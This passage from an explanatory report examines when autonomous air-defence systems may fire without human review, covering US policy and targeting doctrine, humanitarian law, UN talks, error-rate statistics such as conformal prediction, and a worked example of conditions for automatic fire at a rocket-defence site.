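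The Pentagon has few people to make such judgements about AI. The directive requires AI in weapons to follow the department's plan for responsible AI. But 29 of that plan's 64 efforts were incomplete in April 2026, according to a Government Accountability Office report covered in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The office in charge of the plan had filled three of its ten authorised posts. The auditors also surveyed officials on ten AI projects, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The ten projects included tools as well as weapons, so the result is not specific to air defence. Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request would also cut DOT&E's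 funding by two-thirds.

### The revised targeting doctrine

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedure by which US forces decide what to attack. The Pentagon did not publish the text, but Bloomberg reviewed it and reported on it in June, in an article carried by NDTV. A new chapter on the future says that humans initiate actions in current systems, and it envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future wars and rivals' progress in AI may require completely autonomous systems.

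The same edition warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them. Commanders remain responsible for following the law of war and the rules of engagement. Bloomberg's article doesn't mention an error rate that an AI system must meet before it may initiate an action.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". The doctrine's chapter concerns the future, so the statement could accurately describe present practice. It is harder to reconcile with Phalanx, which fires without human approval, unless "AI" excludes programmed rules. The statement also goes beyond what Directive 3000.09 requires. It does not bind a commander as a directive does, so an assessor should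 rely on the written policy and the weapon's actual settings.

Reliability is also at issue in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, an AI company whose models it uses on classified networks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has insisted that the technology is not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The dispute concerns general-purpose models, which are very different from a classifier trained on radar tracks, so it provides no error rate for interception systems.

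### Distinction, precautions and weapons review

International humanitarian law governs how parties fight a war and applies to autonomous weapons as it does to others. Many of its rules on attacks are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts the basic rule of distinction as customary law.

The rule of distinction allows parties to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. It protects an airliner but not a friendly fighter, which is a military object. The rule therefore matters much more to the destruction of Iran Air Flight 655 and Flight PS752 than to the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. Directive 3000.09 is broader, because its definition of an unintended engagement includes force against anything that commanders or operators did not mean to target. Testers can address both the rule and the directive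 by reporting the false alarm rate for civilian aircraft separately from the rate for friendly military aircraft.

Whether a mistaken shot at an airliner breaks the law depends largely on what the people responsible knew or could reasonably have found out. Under the rule on precautions, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian, and must call off the attack if it turns out to be civilian. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances. A second IFF query or a check of the flight plans may be feasible when there is a minute to spare, but may not be when there are only six seconds.

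Precautions can also reduce the number of errors without any change to the classifier. If its false alarm rate is 1 in 4,600 and 4,600 airliners pass during an alert, it will produce one false alarm on average. If the authorities close the airspace and only 46 airliners pass, the expected number falls to 0.01. Canada complained that Iran did not take this precaution in January 2020.

The rules on distinction and precautions also limit when the firing rule can justify a shot. With Bertuccelli's rough figures, a battery should fire at anything with more than about a 1 per cent chance of being a missile. If there is a 99 per cent chance that the target is an airliner, a commander could hardly claim to have directed the shot at a military objective, however great the harm from failing to stop a missile. The protocol does not state a probability at which doubt must stop an attack. The separate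 rule of proportionality prohibits attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage. It applies even when the target is a missile, because debris from an interception can fall on a city.

Article 36 of the protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether the law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Directive 3000.09 requires a similar legal review when a US service acquires or modifies a weapon. The reviewing lawyers need error rates for each condition rather than a single average, since a classifier might be acceptable over a closed stretch of sea and unacceptable beside an airport. For a learned model, they also need to know which version the testers examined.

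None of these rules sets a numerical limit on error rates. A universal limit would be too strict for some systems and too lax for others, because the acceptable rate depends on the base rate and on the harm from each kind of error. But without any limit, two programmes can both claim to meet the same rule even if one's error rate is a hundred times the other's. The limit therefore has to come from the requirements for each system, where a commander can state it and testers can check it.

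### The UN talks and the positions on binding rules

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons but did not settle whether the instrument should be legally binding.

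The Geneva conference also left that question open. According to Anews, it gave the experts a mandate for another two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. The instrument is to address how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement", although the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The experts' recommendation is due in 2028.

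The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted that the conference did not agree to negotiate a binding instrument immediately. It wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the others. It mainly argues that users who cannot predict or limit a weapon's effects will find it difficult to follow the rules that protect civilians. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee supported a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 95 countries that spoke in favour of a treaty at the conference.

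According to Anews, major military powers, including the United States and Russia, opposed an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. States on this side of the debate consider existing humanitarian law adequate. The convention works by consensus, so a few states can block what most others want.

Opponents of new rules are right that the law already forbids attacks on airliners and requires precautions. New rules would add most where that law is vague, for example on how predictable a weapon must be before a force may use it. A rule on predictability could make it an international duty to test learned classifiers against an informed adversary. It would still need a way to measure predictability, and other governments would have little chance to check the results while test reports remain secret.

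### Whether defensive systems need different rules

There are reasons to treat air defence more leniently than a weapon that searches for people on the ground. An interceptor usually aims at a missile or a drone, works in a limited area and may have only seconds to fire. In a mass attack, human review can do more harm than good. The exemption in Directive 3000.09 reflects these reasons. The ICRC's proposal would also treat the two differently, restricting a system that fired only at uncrewed objects but not banning it unless its behaviour was too unpredictable. Crewed aircraft are a harder case, because destroying one will often kill the people inside.

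Additional Protocol I defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in defence", so its rules on distinction and precautions also apply to interceptors. An identification made in defence can still be wrong. The air defence crews that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and Flight PS752, killing 466 people in total, were expecting an attack.

The circumstances of use are a better basis for different rules than the word "defensive". A short-range gun on a ship in empty waters and a long-range missile battery near an international airport are both defensive, but the gun puts few bystanders at risk and the battery puts thousands at risk. The US exemption takes some circumstances into account. It requires that an operator supervise the system, that the attack be urgent or very large, and that there be people to protect, but it has no condition about nearby civilian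 air traffic.

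## Deciding which engagements may go without review, and when to withdraw permission

A commander can permit fire without review for one class of target, in one place, for a limited time, and only while certain sensors are working. Approving or forbidding it for a whole weapon system makes little sense, because a classifier that is reliable enough over an empty range can be far too unreliable beside an airport. Its error rates also change with the weather, the number of objects in the sky and the state of the sensors.

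### Permission for a class, a place, a time and a sensor state

Phalanx shows why permission to fire without review is too broad when it covers a whole weapon. Slides from its manufacturer, Raytheon, list what the gun has been tested against, including anti-ship missiles, mortar shells, jets, helicopters, small boats and a swimmer. A commander who allowed the gun to fire automatically at anything it can track would be applying the same rule to a mortar shell and a helicopter.

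US forces already have a way to give narrower permission. The Department of the Army's *Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System (C-UAS)* (2023) describes three weapon control statuses for use against drones. Under "weapons free", a unit may engage any drone it has not positively identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", it may engage only drones identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold" it may fire only in self-defence or on orders. A status can apply to a weapon, a volume of airspace or a type of aircraft, so a brigade can be "free" against drones in one valley and "tight" against helicopters everywhere.

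Directive 3000.09 adds limits on time and area. In an annotated copy published by the think tank CNAS (2023), Scharre notes that the previous version limited only the duration of an engagement. In his reading, the Pentagon can no longer field autonomous weapons that are "unbounded in time and geography".

Permission should also depend on whether the sensors are working. On USS Gettysburg, the new watch did not know that IFF had failed. If permission to fire automatically had required a working IFF set, somebody would have had to check that it worked.

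### Why rockets are an easier case than drones

Once its motor burns out, an unguided rocket moves like a mortar shell, under gravity and air resistance alone. In three seconds, gravity pulls it about 44 metres below a straight-line path. An aircraft in level flight keeps to a straight line because its wings or rotors hold it up. A few seconds of accurate tracking can therefore distinguish most aircraft from most rockets, whether the software uses a programmed rule or a learned model.

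The software can also calculate where a falling object will land. CSIS's *Iron Dome (Israel)* describes Iron Dome as a mobile system for intercepting short-range rockets and artillery. It plots each object's path and looks for an intercept only if the object threatens a protected area, according to Defense Update's *Iron Dome Battle management Demonstrated*. The system would therefore engage a passing aircraft only if the aircraft resembled a rocket and also appeared to be heading for a defended area. A helicopter landing at the base meets the second condition, so only the shape of its path would prevent an engagement.

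Drones and cruise missiles can steer and stay airborne as aircraft do. A classifier may correctly recognise a drone but not be able to tell whose it is. The Department of the Army warns that many friendly drones have no IFF and look similar or identical to hostile ones. Permission to fire at drones without review is hard to justify unless friendly aircraft stay out of the area or the system has some other way to recognise them.

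A shot at a correctly labelled target can still be unsafe, because the projectile can hit something else. The US Army's counter-rocket, artillery and mortar system (C-RAM) is a land-based adaptation of Phalanx. Northrop Grumman's *Forward Area Air Defense Command and Control* (2020), a data sheet for software used with C-RAM, says airspace clearance has to allow for where nearby tracked objects could move during the whole engagement. A helicopter flying at 70 metres a second could be anywhere within 700 metres of its starting point after ten seconds.

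Forces can still choose to keep a person involved. Defense Update reports that Iron Dome calculates more than 800 possible intercepts for each target within a few seconds, proposes one and prompts an operator for permission to launch. Block's *A Laws of War Review of Contemporary Land-Based Missile Defence System* also describes Iron Dome as "human-in-the-loop". According to the Raytheon slides, the land-based Phalanx can operate with a person in the loop, autonomously or as part of a larger system.

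### Acting on clear cases and referring the rest

Permission to engage without review can also exclude doubtful tracks. In selective classification, which dates back to a 1970 paper by Chow, the software classifies a case only if its confidence exceeds a threshold, and otherwise abstains. An interception system abstains by referring the track to a person.

*Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) defines two measures of such a classifier. Coverage is the share of cases that it decides, and selective risk is its average loss on those cases, here the share it gets wrong. The risk-coverage curve plots the two against each other at every possible threshold. The table shows an invented test of 1,000 tracks, and its last column gives the highest error rate compatible with each result at 95 per cent confidence.

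| Decide only if confidence is at least | Tracks decided | Errors | Coverage | Selective risk | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1,000 | 40 | 100 per cent | 4.0 per cent | 5.2 per cent |
| 0.80 | 900 | 18 | 90 per cent | 2.0 per cent | 3.0 per cent |
| 0.95 | 700 | 3 | 70 per cent | 0.4 per cent | 1.1 per cent |
| 0.99 | 400 | 0 | 40 per cent | 0 | 0.7 per cent |
| 0.999 | 40 | 0 | 4 per cent | 0 | 7.2 per cent |

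The last row is the least informative, even though it shows no errors, because 40 tracks are too few to rule out an error rate of 7 per cent. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) advises against interpreting the risk when the software has decided fewer than 50 cases.

Picking the best row after seeing the results also makes the classifier look better than it is. To get 95 per cent confidence in all five bounds at once, testers can require 99 per cent for each, which raises the bound in the fourth row from 0.7 to 1.1 per cent. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a paper on identifying molecules, uses an algorithm that takes a target risk and a confidence level and returns a suitable threshold. The paper then checks the result on separate data.

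A high threshold also gives reviewers more work. If 20 tracks arrive in a minute, two might go to a reviewer at a threshold of 0.80 and six at 0.95. A reviewer who needs 20 seconds for each track can handle only three per minute.

Selective risk weights a missed rocket and a mislabelled helicopter equally, so testers should plot a separate curve for harmless aircraft. Abstention works only if the classifier tends to assign low confidence to its wrong answers, because the system will not refer a helicopter for review if the classifier labels it a rocket with high confidence.

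### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction chooses a threshold by a procedure that comes with a mathematical guarantee. Instead of a single label, it gives each track a list of plausible classes. The usual version has four steps:

1. Set aside *n* labelled tracks that played no part in training.
2. For each one, calculate 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class.
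3. Sort these values from smallest to largest and take number *k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ as the limit *q*, where ε is the tolerated error rate and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new track, list every class with a probability of at least 1 − *q*.

With 999 tracks and ε = 0.01, *k* is 990. If the 990th value is 0.9, the software lists every class with a probability of at least 0.1. A track with a 0.95 probability of being hostile is listed only as "hostile", so the system may fire. A track with a 0.60 probability of being hostile is listed as both "hostile" and "harmless", so it goes to a person.

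The guarantee requires the 999 old tracks and the new one to be exchangeable, which means that every order of the 1,000 is equally likely. The new track's value *s*ₙ₊₁ is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the sorted list. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025), which uses the method to warn of danger during test flights, gives the general result, where *s*₍ₖ₎ is the *k*th smallest of the old values:

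P(*s*ₙ₊₁ ≤ *s*₍ₖ₎) ≥ *k* / (*n* + 1)

Here the right-hand side is 990/1,000, so the list contains the true class at least 99 per cent of the time. This holds for any classifier, even a badly calibrated one, though a poor classifier will produce many lists with both classes. (Papers on conformal prediction call this percentage "coverage" too, but it is not the share of cases decided.)

### Rare classes and changed conditions

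The 99 per cent guarantee is an average over all tracks. Suppose a base sees 9,950 rockets and 50 helicopters, and the software lists only "rocket" for every track. The list is right for 99.5 per cent of tracks, so the software meets the guarantee while mislabelling every helicopter. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) notes that average coverage does not imply coverage of each subgroup.

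Developers can instead run the procedure separately for each class. The chance that a harmless aircraft gets a list without "harmless" is then at most ε. But the method needs at least 1/ε − 1 examples of the class, or 1,999 harmless tracks for a limit of 1 in 2,000. With fewer, *k* is larger than *n*, and the software has to put "harmless" on every list and refer every track. *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification* (2025) reports a milder form of this problem, in which classes with few examples get noisy thresholds and overly long lists.

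Even 1,999 tracks provide less assurance than they seem to. The limit of 1 in 2,000 is an average over all the sets of tracks that developers might have collected. For any particular set, there is a 37 per cent chance that the true error rate is above that limit. To be 95 per cent confident that it is not, the developers need about 6,000 tracks without an error, as in an ordinary test.

Some methods compromise between the average guarantee and the separate one. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ding, Fermanian and Salmon, 2025) sets thresholds between the two, which gives rare classes more protection without making the lists extremely long. *Conformal Prediction with Macro-Coverage Guarantees* (2026) guarantees an average in which every class has equal weight. With two classes and a 99 per cent guarantee, coverage for helicopters could still be as low as 98 per cent,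 a false alarm rate of 1 in 50.

The guarantee can also fail badly when conditions change. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five models that predict kidney disease, with a target that their lists contain the right answer 90 per cent of the time. Four of the five met that target on patients from the original dataset. On patients from another database, the lists contained the right answer only 21 to 25 per cent of the time, whereas picking one of the two possible answers at random would have been right half the time.

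Developers can sometimes repair the method by giving more weight to the old examples that are most typical of the new conditions. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) reports that this restores the guarantee if developers know exactly how much more or less common each kind of input has become, and if inputs that look the same still have the same chance of belonging to each class. Neither condition is likely to hold in an attack. Weighting cannot represent a type of missile that is absent from the old data, and an opponent who imitates friendly aircraft makes a track that looks friendly more likely to be hostile.

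### A worked decision for a rocket-defence site

The figures in this example are invented. Insurgents fire rockets at a base that has a gun, a radar and an infrared camera. A learned model combines the readings from the two sensors into one score. The commander is considering automatic fire in the northern sector for three months and expects 100 rockets and 200 harmless flights there in that time. Two of the flights will probably have a dead transponder.

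The commander states in writing that a false engagement is 20 times as bad as a missed rocket. If the gun always hits, the firing rule gives a threshold of 20/21, or about 0.95. A person will review tracks that score between 0.05 and 0.95.

By the same ratio, automatic fire is better than no defence if the false alarm rate is below 1/20 × 100/200, or 1 in 40. At that rate the gun would wrongly shoot down five aircraft in three months. Because people could review the shots instead, the commander sets a much stricter limit of 0.1 expected false engagements over the same period, or an average of 1 in 2,000 flights.

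| Question | Test | Result at 95 per cent confidence | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary flights | 60,000 tracks, worth 7,500 independent ones; no error | Below 1 in 2,500 | Yes |
| Descending aircraft with dead transponders | 300 staged flights; no error | Below 1 in 100 | Yes |
| Calibration near the threshold | 90 tracks scored 0.95 to 0.97; all were rockets | At least 96.7 per cent are rockets | Yes |
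| Load of 40 objects at once | 6,000 simulated aircraft; no error | Below 1 in 2,000 | Yes |
| Deception by a team that knows the software | 6,000 simulated attempts to make an aircraft look like a rocket; none worked | Below 1 in 2,000 | Yes |
| Heavy rain | 400 aircraft; 12 errors | About 3 per cent | No |

The limit of 0.1 expected false engagements applies to the first two results combined. The expected number is at most 198/2,500 + 2/100, or about 0.099, so the system passes. One false alarm among the ordinary flights would have raised the first term alone to about 0.125, and the system would have failed.

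The radar alone mistook 60 of the 60,000 aircraft for rockets, and the camera alone mistook 300. If their errors were independent, both would mistake the same aircraft for a rocket an average of 0.3 times in 60,000, and the testers saw no such case. The limit of 1 in 2,500 does not assume that the errors are independent, because the testers measured the combined output directly.

The testers also introduced faults. The software correctly referred every track to a person when they switched off the camera, but it did not respond for 40 minutes after they rotated the radar's reference for north. The commander therefore requires an hourly check of the radar against an aircraft whose position the base already knows.

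The deception team also tried to hide rockets and succeeded in 24 of 200 attempts. This is a serious weakness, but not a reason to prefer review, because a reviewer sees only the tracks the software flags or refers.

Mortars, artillery and rockets leave soldiers just seconds to take cover, according to the U.S. Army's *C-RAM transforms defense tactics*, and a reviewer has no more time than they do. In exercises at this base, reviewers caught 90 per cent of false alarms, wrongly vetoed 1 per cent of rockets and were too late for another 20 per cent. In tests, the software scored 94 per cent of 1,200 rockets above the threshold. Reviewing every shot would therefore let through about 20 more rockets in three months than automatic fire would, and would prevent at most 0.09 false engagements. It would be better only if a false engagement were more than about 220 times as bad as a missed rocket.

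Heavy rain reverses the result. It obscures the camera's view and adds clutter to the radar, so both sensors get worse. With the same mix of 100 rockets and 200 flights, an error rate of 3 per cent means six false engagements, which do as much harm as 120 missed rockets. With review, there would be 0.6 false engagements and about 20 additional missed rockets, which together do as much harm as about 32 missed rockets. A person therefore has to approve each shot in heavy rain.

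The commander's order permits automatic fire at rockets and mortar shells that are due to land inside the base, in the northern sector, until a fixed date. It applies only when the tested version of the software is running, both sensors are working, there is no heavy rain, no more than 40 objects are in the air, and no friendly aircraft could move into the line of fire. It does not cover drones, whatever their score.

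### Monitoring after deployment

DoD (2024), the Pentagon's manual for operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, requires programme managers to set the criteria for retesting in advance. Test organisations must support timely detection of changes in the input data. They must also support ways to monitor a fielded system, such as automatic alerts and reverting to an earlier version or a safer mode. The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and does not apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI.

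Sensor checks come first because they are simple and need no statistics. The system can send an IFF query to a transponder known to work, compare clocks, and confirm that a fixed object still appears in the same direction. If a check fails, the permission that depends on that sensor should end automatically.

A drift alarm compares recent inputs or scores with those from the tests. It can detect a change that isn't an equipment fault, such as a new helicopter type at the base, but it also gives false alarms. If the software checks once an hour and wrongly reports a change in 1 per cent of checks, the base will lose its permission needlessly about every four days. A rate of 0.1 per cent would reduce that to about once every six weeks, but the alarm would respond more slowly to a real change.

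### Error estimates without labels

Neither kind of check measures the error rate. The label-free method of Zang and colleagues estimates it by matching the detector's probabilities for a batch of radar returns with a set of labels in the same proportions as in the training data. It chooses the match with the smallest total difference between the probabilities and the labels.

Suppose a quarter of the training examples were targets, and the detector gives four new returns target probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1. The method therefore assigns one "target" label and three "clutter" labels. The assignment with the smallest total mismatch gives "target" to the first return, with a mismatch of 0.1, and "clutter" to the others, with mismatches of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1. The average mismatch, 0.4, is the estimated error rate. Average confidence would give an estimate of only 0.2, because it uses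 the detector's own labels, which count three of the four returns as targets.

A refined version counts the costs above a limit instead of averaging them, so that a few extreme values cannot dominate the estimate. The researchers set the limit using labelled data, where they know the true error rate. With a limit of 0.5, two of the four costs would count, giving an estimated error rate of 50 per cent.

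On the Yantai recordings, the basic version was off by 3.8 percentage points with two classes and 9.5 with five. The refined version was off by 2.2 and 6.2 points, and the best of the five older methods was off by 27.1 and 31.4.

Zang and colleagues also proved that the basic estimate cannot fall below half the gap between the class proportions that the detector reports and the true ones. The estimate therefore cannot be near zero when the detector labels far too many things as targets. But both the proof and the method assume that the true proportions are the same as in training. The researchers acknowledge that one generally cannot determine a detector's true performance from unlabeled outputs without some such assumption.

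Other methods estimate how the proportions have changed. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) explains that they need the opposite assumption, that each class still produces the same sensor readings. A mass attack breaks both assumptions because it changes the share of threats and the quality of the tracks. The rocket-defence site could still use the radar method between attacks, when nearly everything in the sky is harmless, but it should not rely on a new estimate made during an attack.

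### Incidents and new software

The base should record every referral, every shot that a person stopped and every near miss, and find out afterwards what the object was. If the system is within the commander's limit of 0.1 false engagements in three months, the chance of one or more in that time is less than 10 per cent. A single false engagement is therefore a good reason to doubt the tests and to suspend the permission until investigators know the cause. The other conditions may still be sound if they trace it to a faulty camera, but if they find no cause, nobody can tell which parts of the permission are still safe.

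A new software version needs new evidence, even if the developers changed it only to correct a known error. Testers can replay the recorded flights and compare the two versions, but the results become less reliable as the same test set is reused. If developers submit 20 versions that are each just bad enough to have a 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. DoD addresses part of this problem by requiring an independent set of test data that developers never see, and by expanding that set over time.

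### When permission ends during an attack

Critics can object that the conditions for permission are most likely to fail during a heavy attack, when defenders most need automatic fire. At the example base, permission ends when the 41st object appears. CEPA's *Iron Dome Shows AI's Risks and Rewards* reports as many as 130 missiles in a single attack on Israel. Under a strict limit, one reviewer could have to review every engagement in an attack of that size.

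The worked example shows when the objection is right. For every rocket that the gun would have engaged automatically, review lets through about 0.2 more, while it catches 90 per cent of false alarms, each 20 times as bad as a missed rocket. Withdrawing permission then does more good than harm only if the false alarm rate is above

0.2 / (0.9 × 20) × rockets / friendly aircraft, or 1/90 × rockets / friendly aircraft.

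The highest acceptable error rate for engagements without review is 1 in 1,800 in a quiet week with one rocket and 20 friendly aircraft. In an attack with 40 rockets and two friendly aircraft, it is 22 per cent, or higher if reviewers fall behind. A drift alarm that suggests an error rate of 2 per cent should therefore end permission to engage without review in a quiet week, but withdrawal can usually wait during a heavy attack.

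Some faults should end permission to fire without review immediately. If the radar has lost its alignment, as the Iranian unit's had before it shot down Flight PS752, the software may be wrong about every friendly aircraft at once, and no earlier test gives its error rate. The commander needs to decide in advance which faults end permission immediately and which end it after the attack, because nobody can work this out in the seconds before a rocket lands.

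The base can withdraw permission only in sectors with friendly aircraft, requiring approval for engagements there and keeping automatic fire elsewhere. It can also send its own aircraft away. If only two strayed into the sector in heavy rain instead of 200, the expected number of false engagements would fall from six to 0.06, and automatic fire would again do less harm than review. Moving the aircraft takes minutes, so the order has to go out when the rain or the attack begins. Returning to an earlier version of the software is quicker, but it helps only if the new version caused the problem.

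A person who has watched the software for months and suddenly has to approve shots will probably do worse than one who approves them every day. *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, published by JAPCC, a NATO-accredited centre for air power, recommends regular practice with simulated critical events. In some drills, the base should withdraw permission without warning and count how many rockets get through in the first minute.

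Warnings and shelters protect people whether or not a system has permission to fire without review. C-RAM intercepts rockets and also warns soldiers, and Israel combines Iron Dome with early warning and measures to limit damage. The Department of the Army also lists dispersing units and hardening their positions as protective measures. A base with good shelters suffers less harm when a rocket gets through, so it can withdraw permission sooner.
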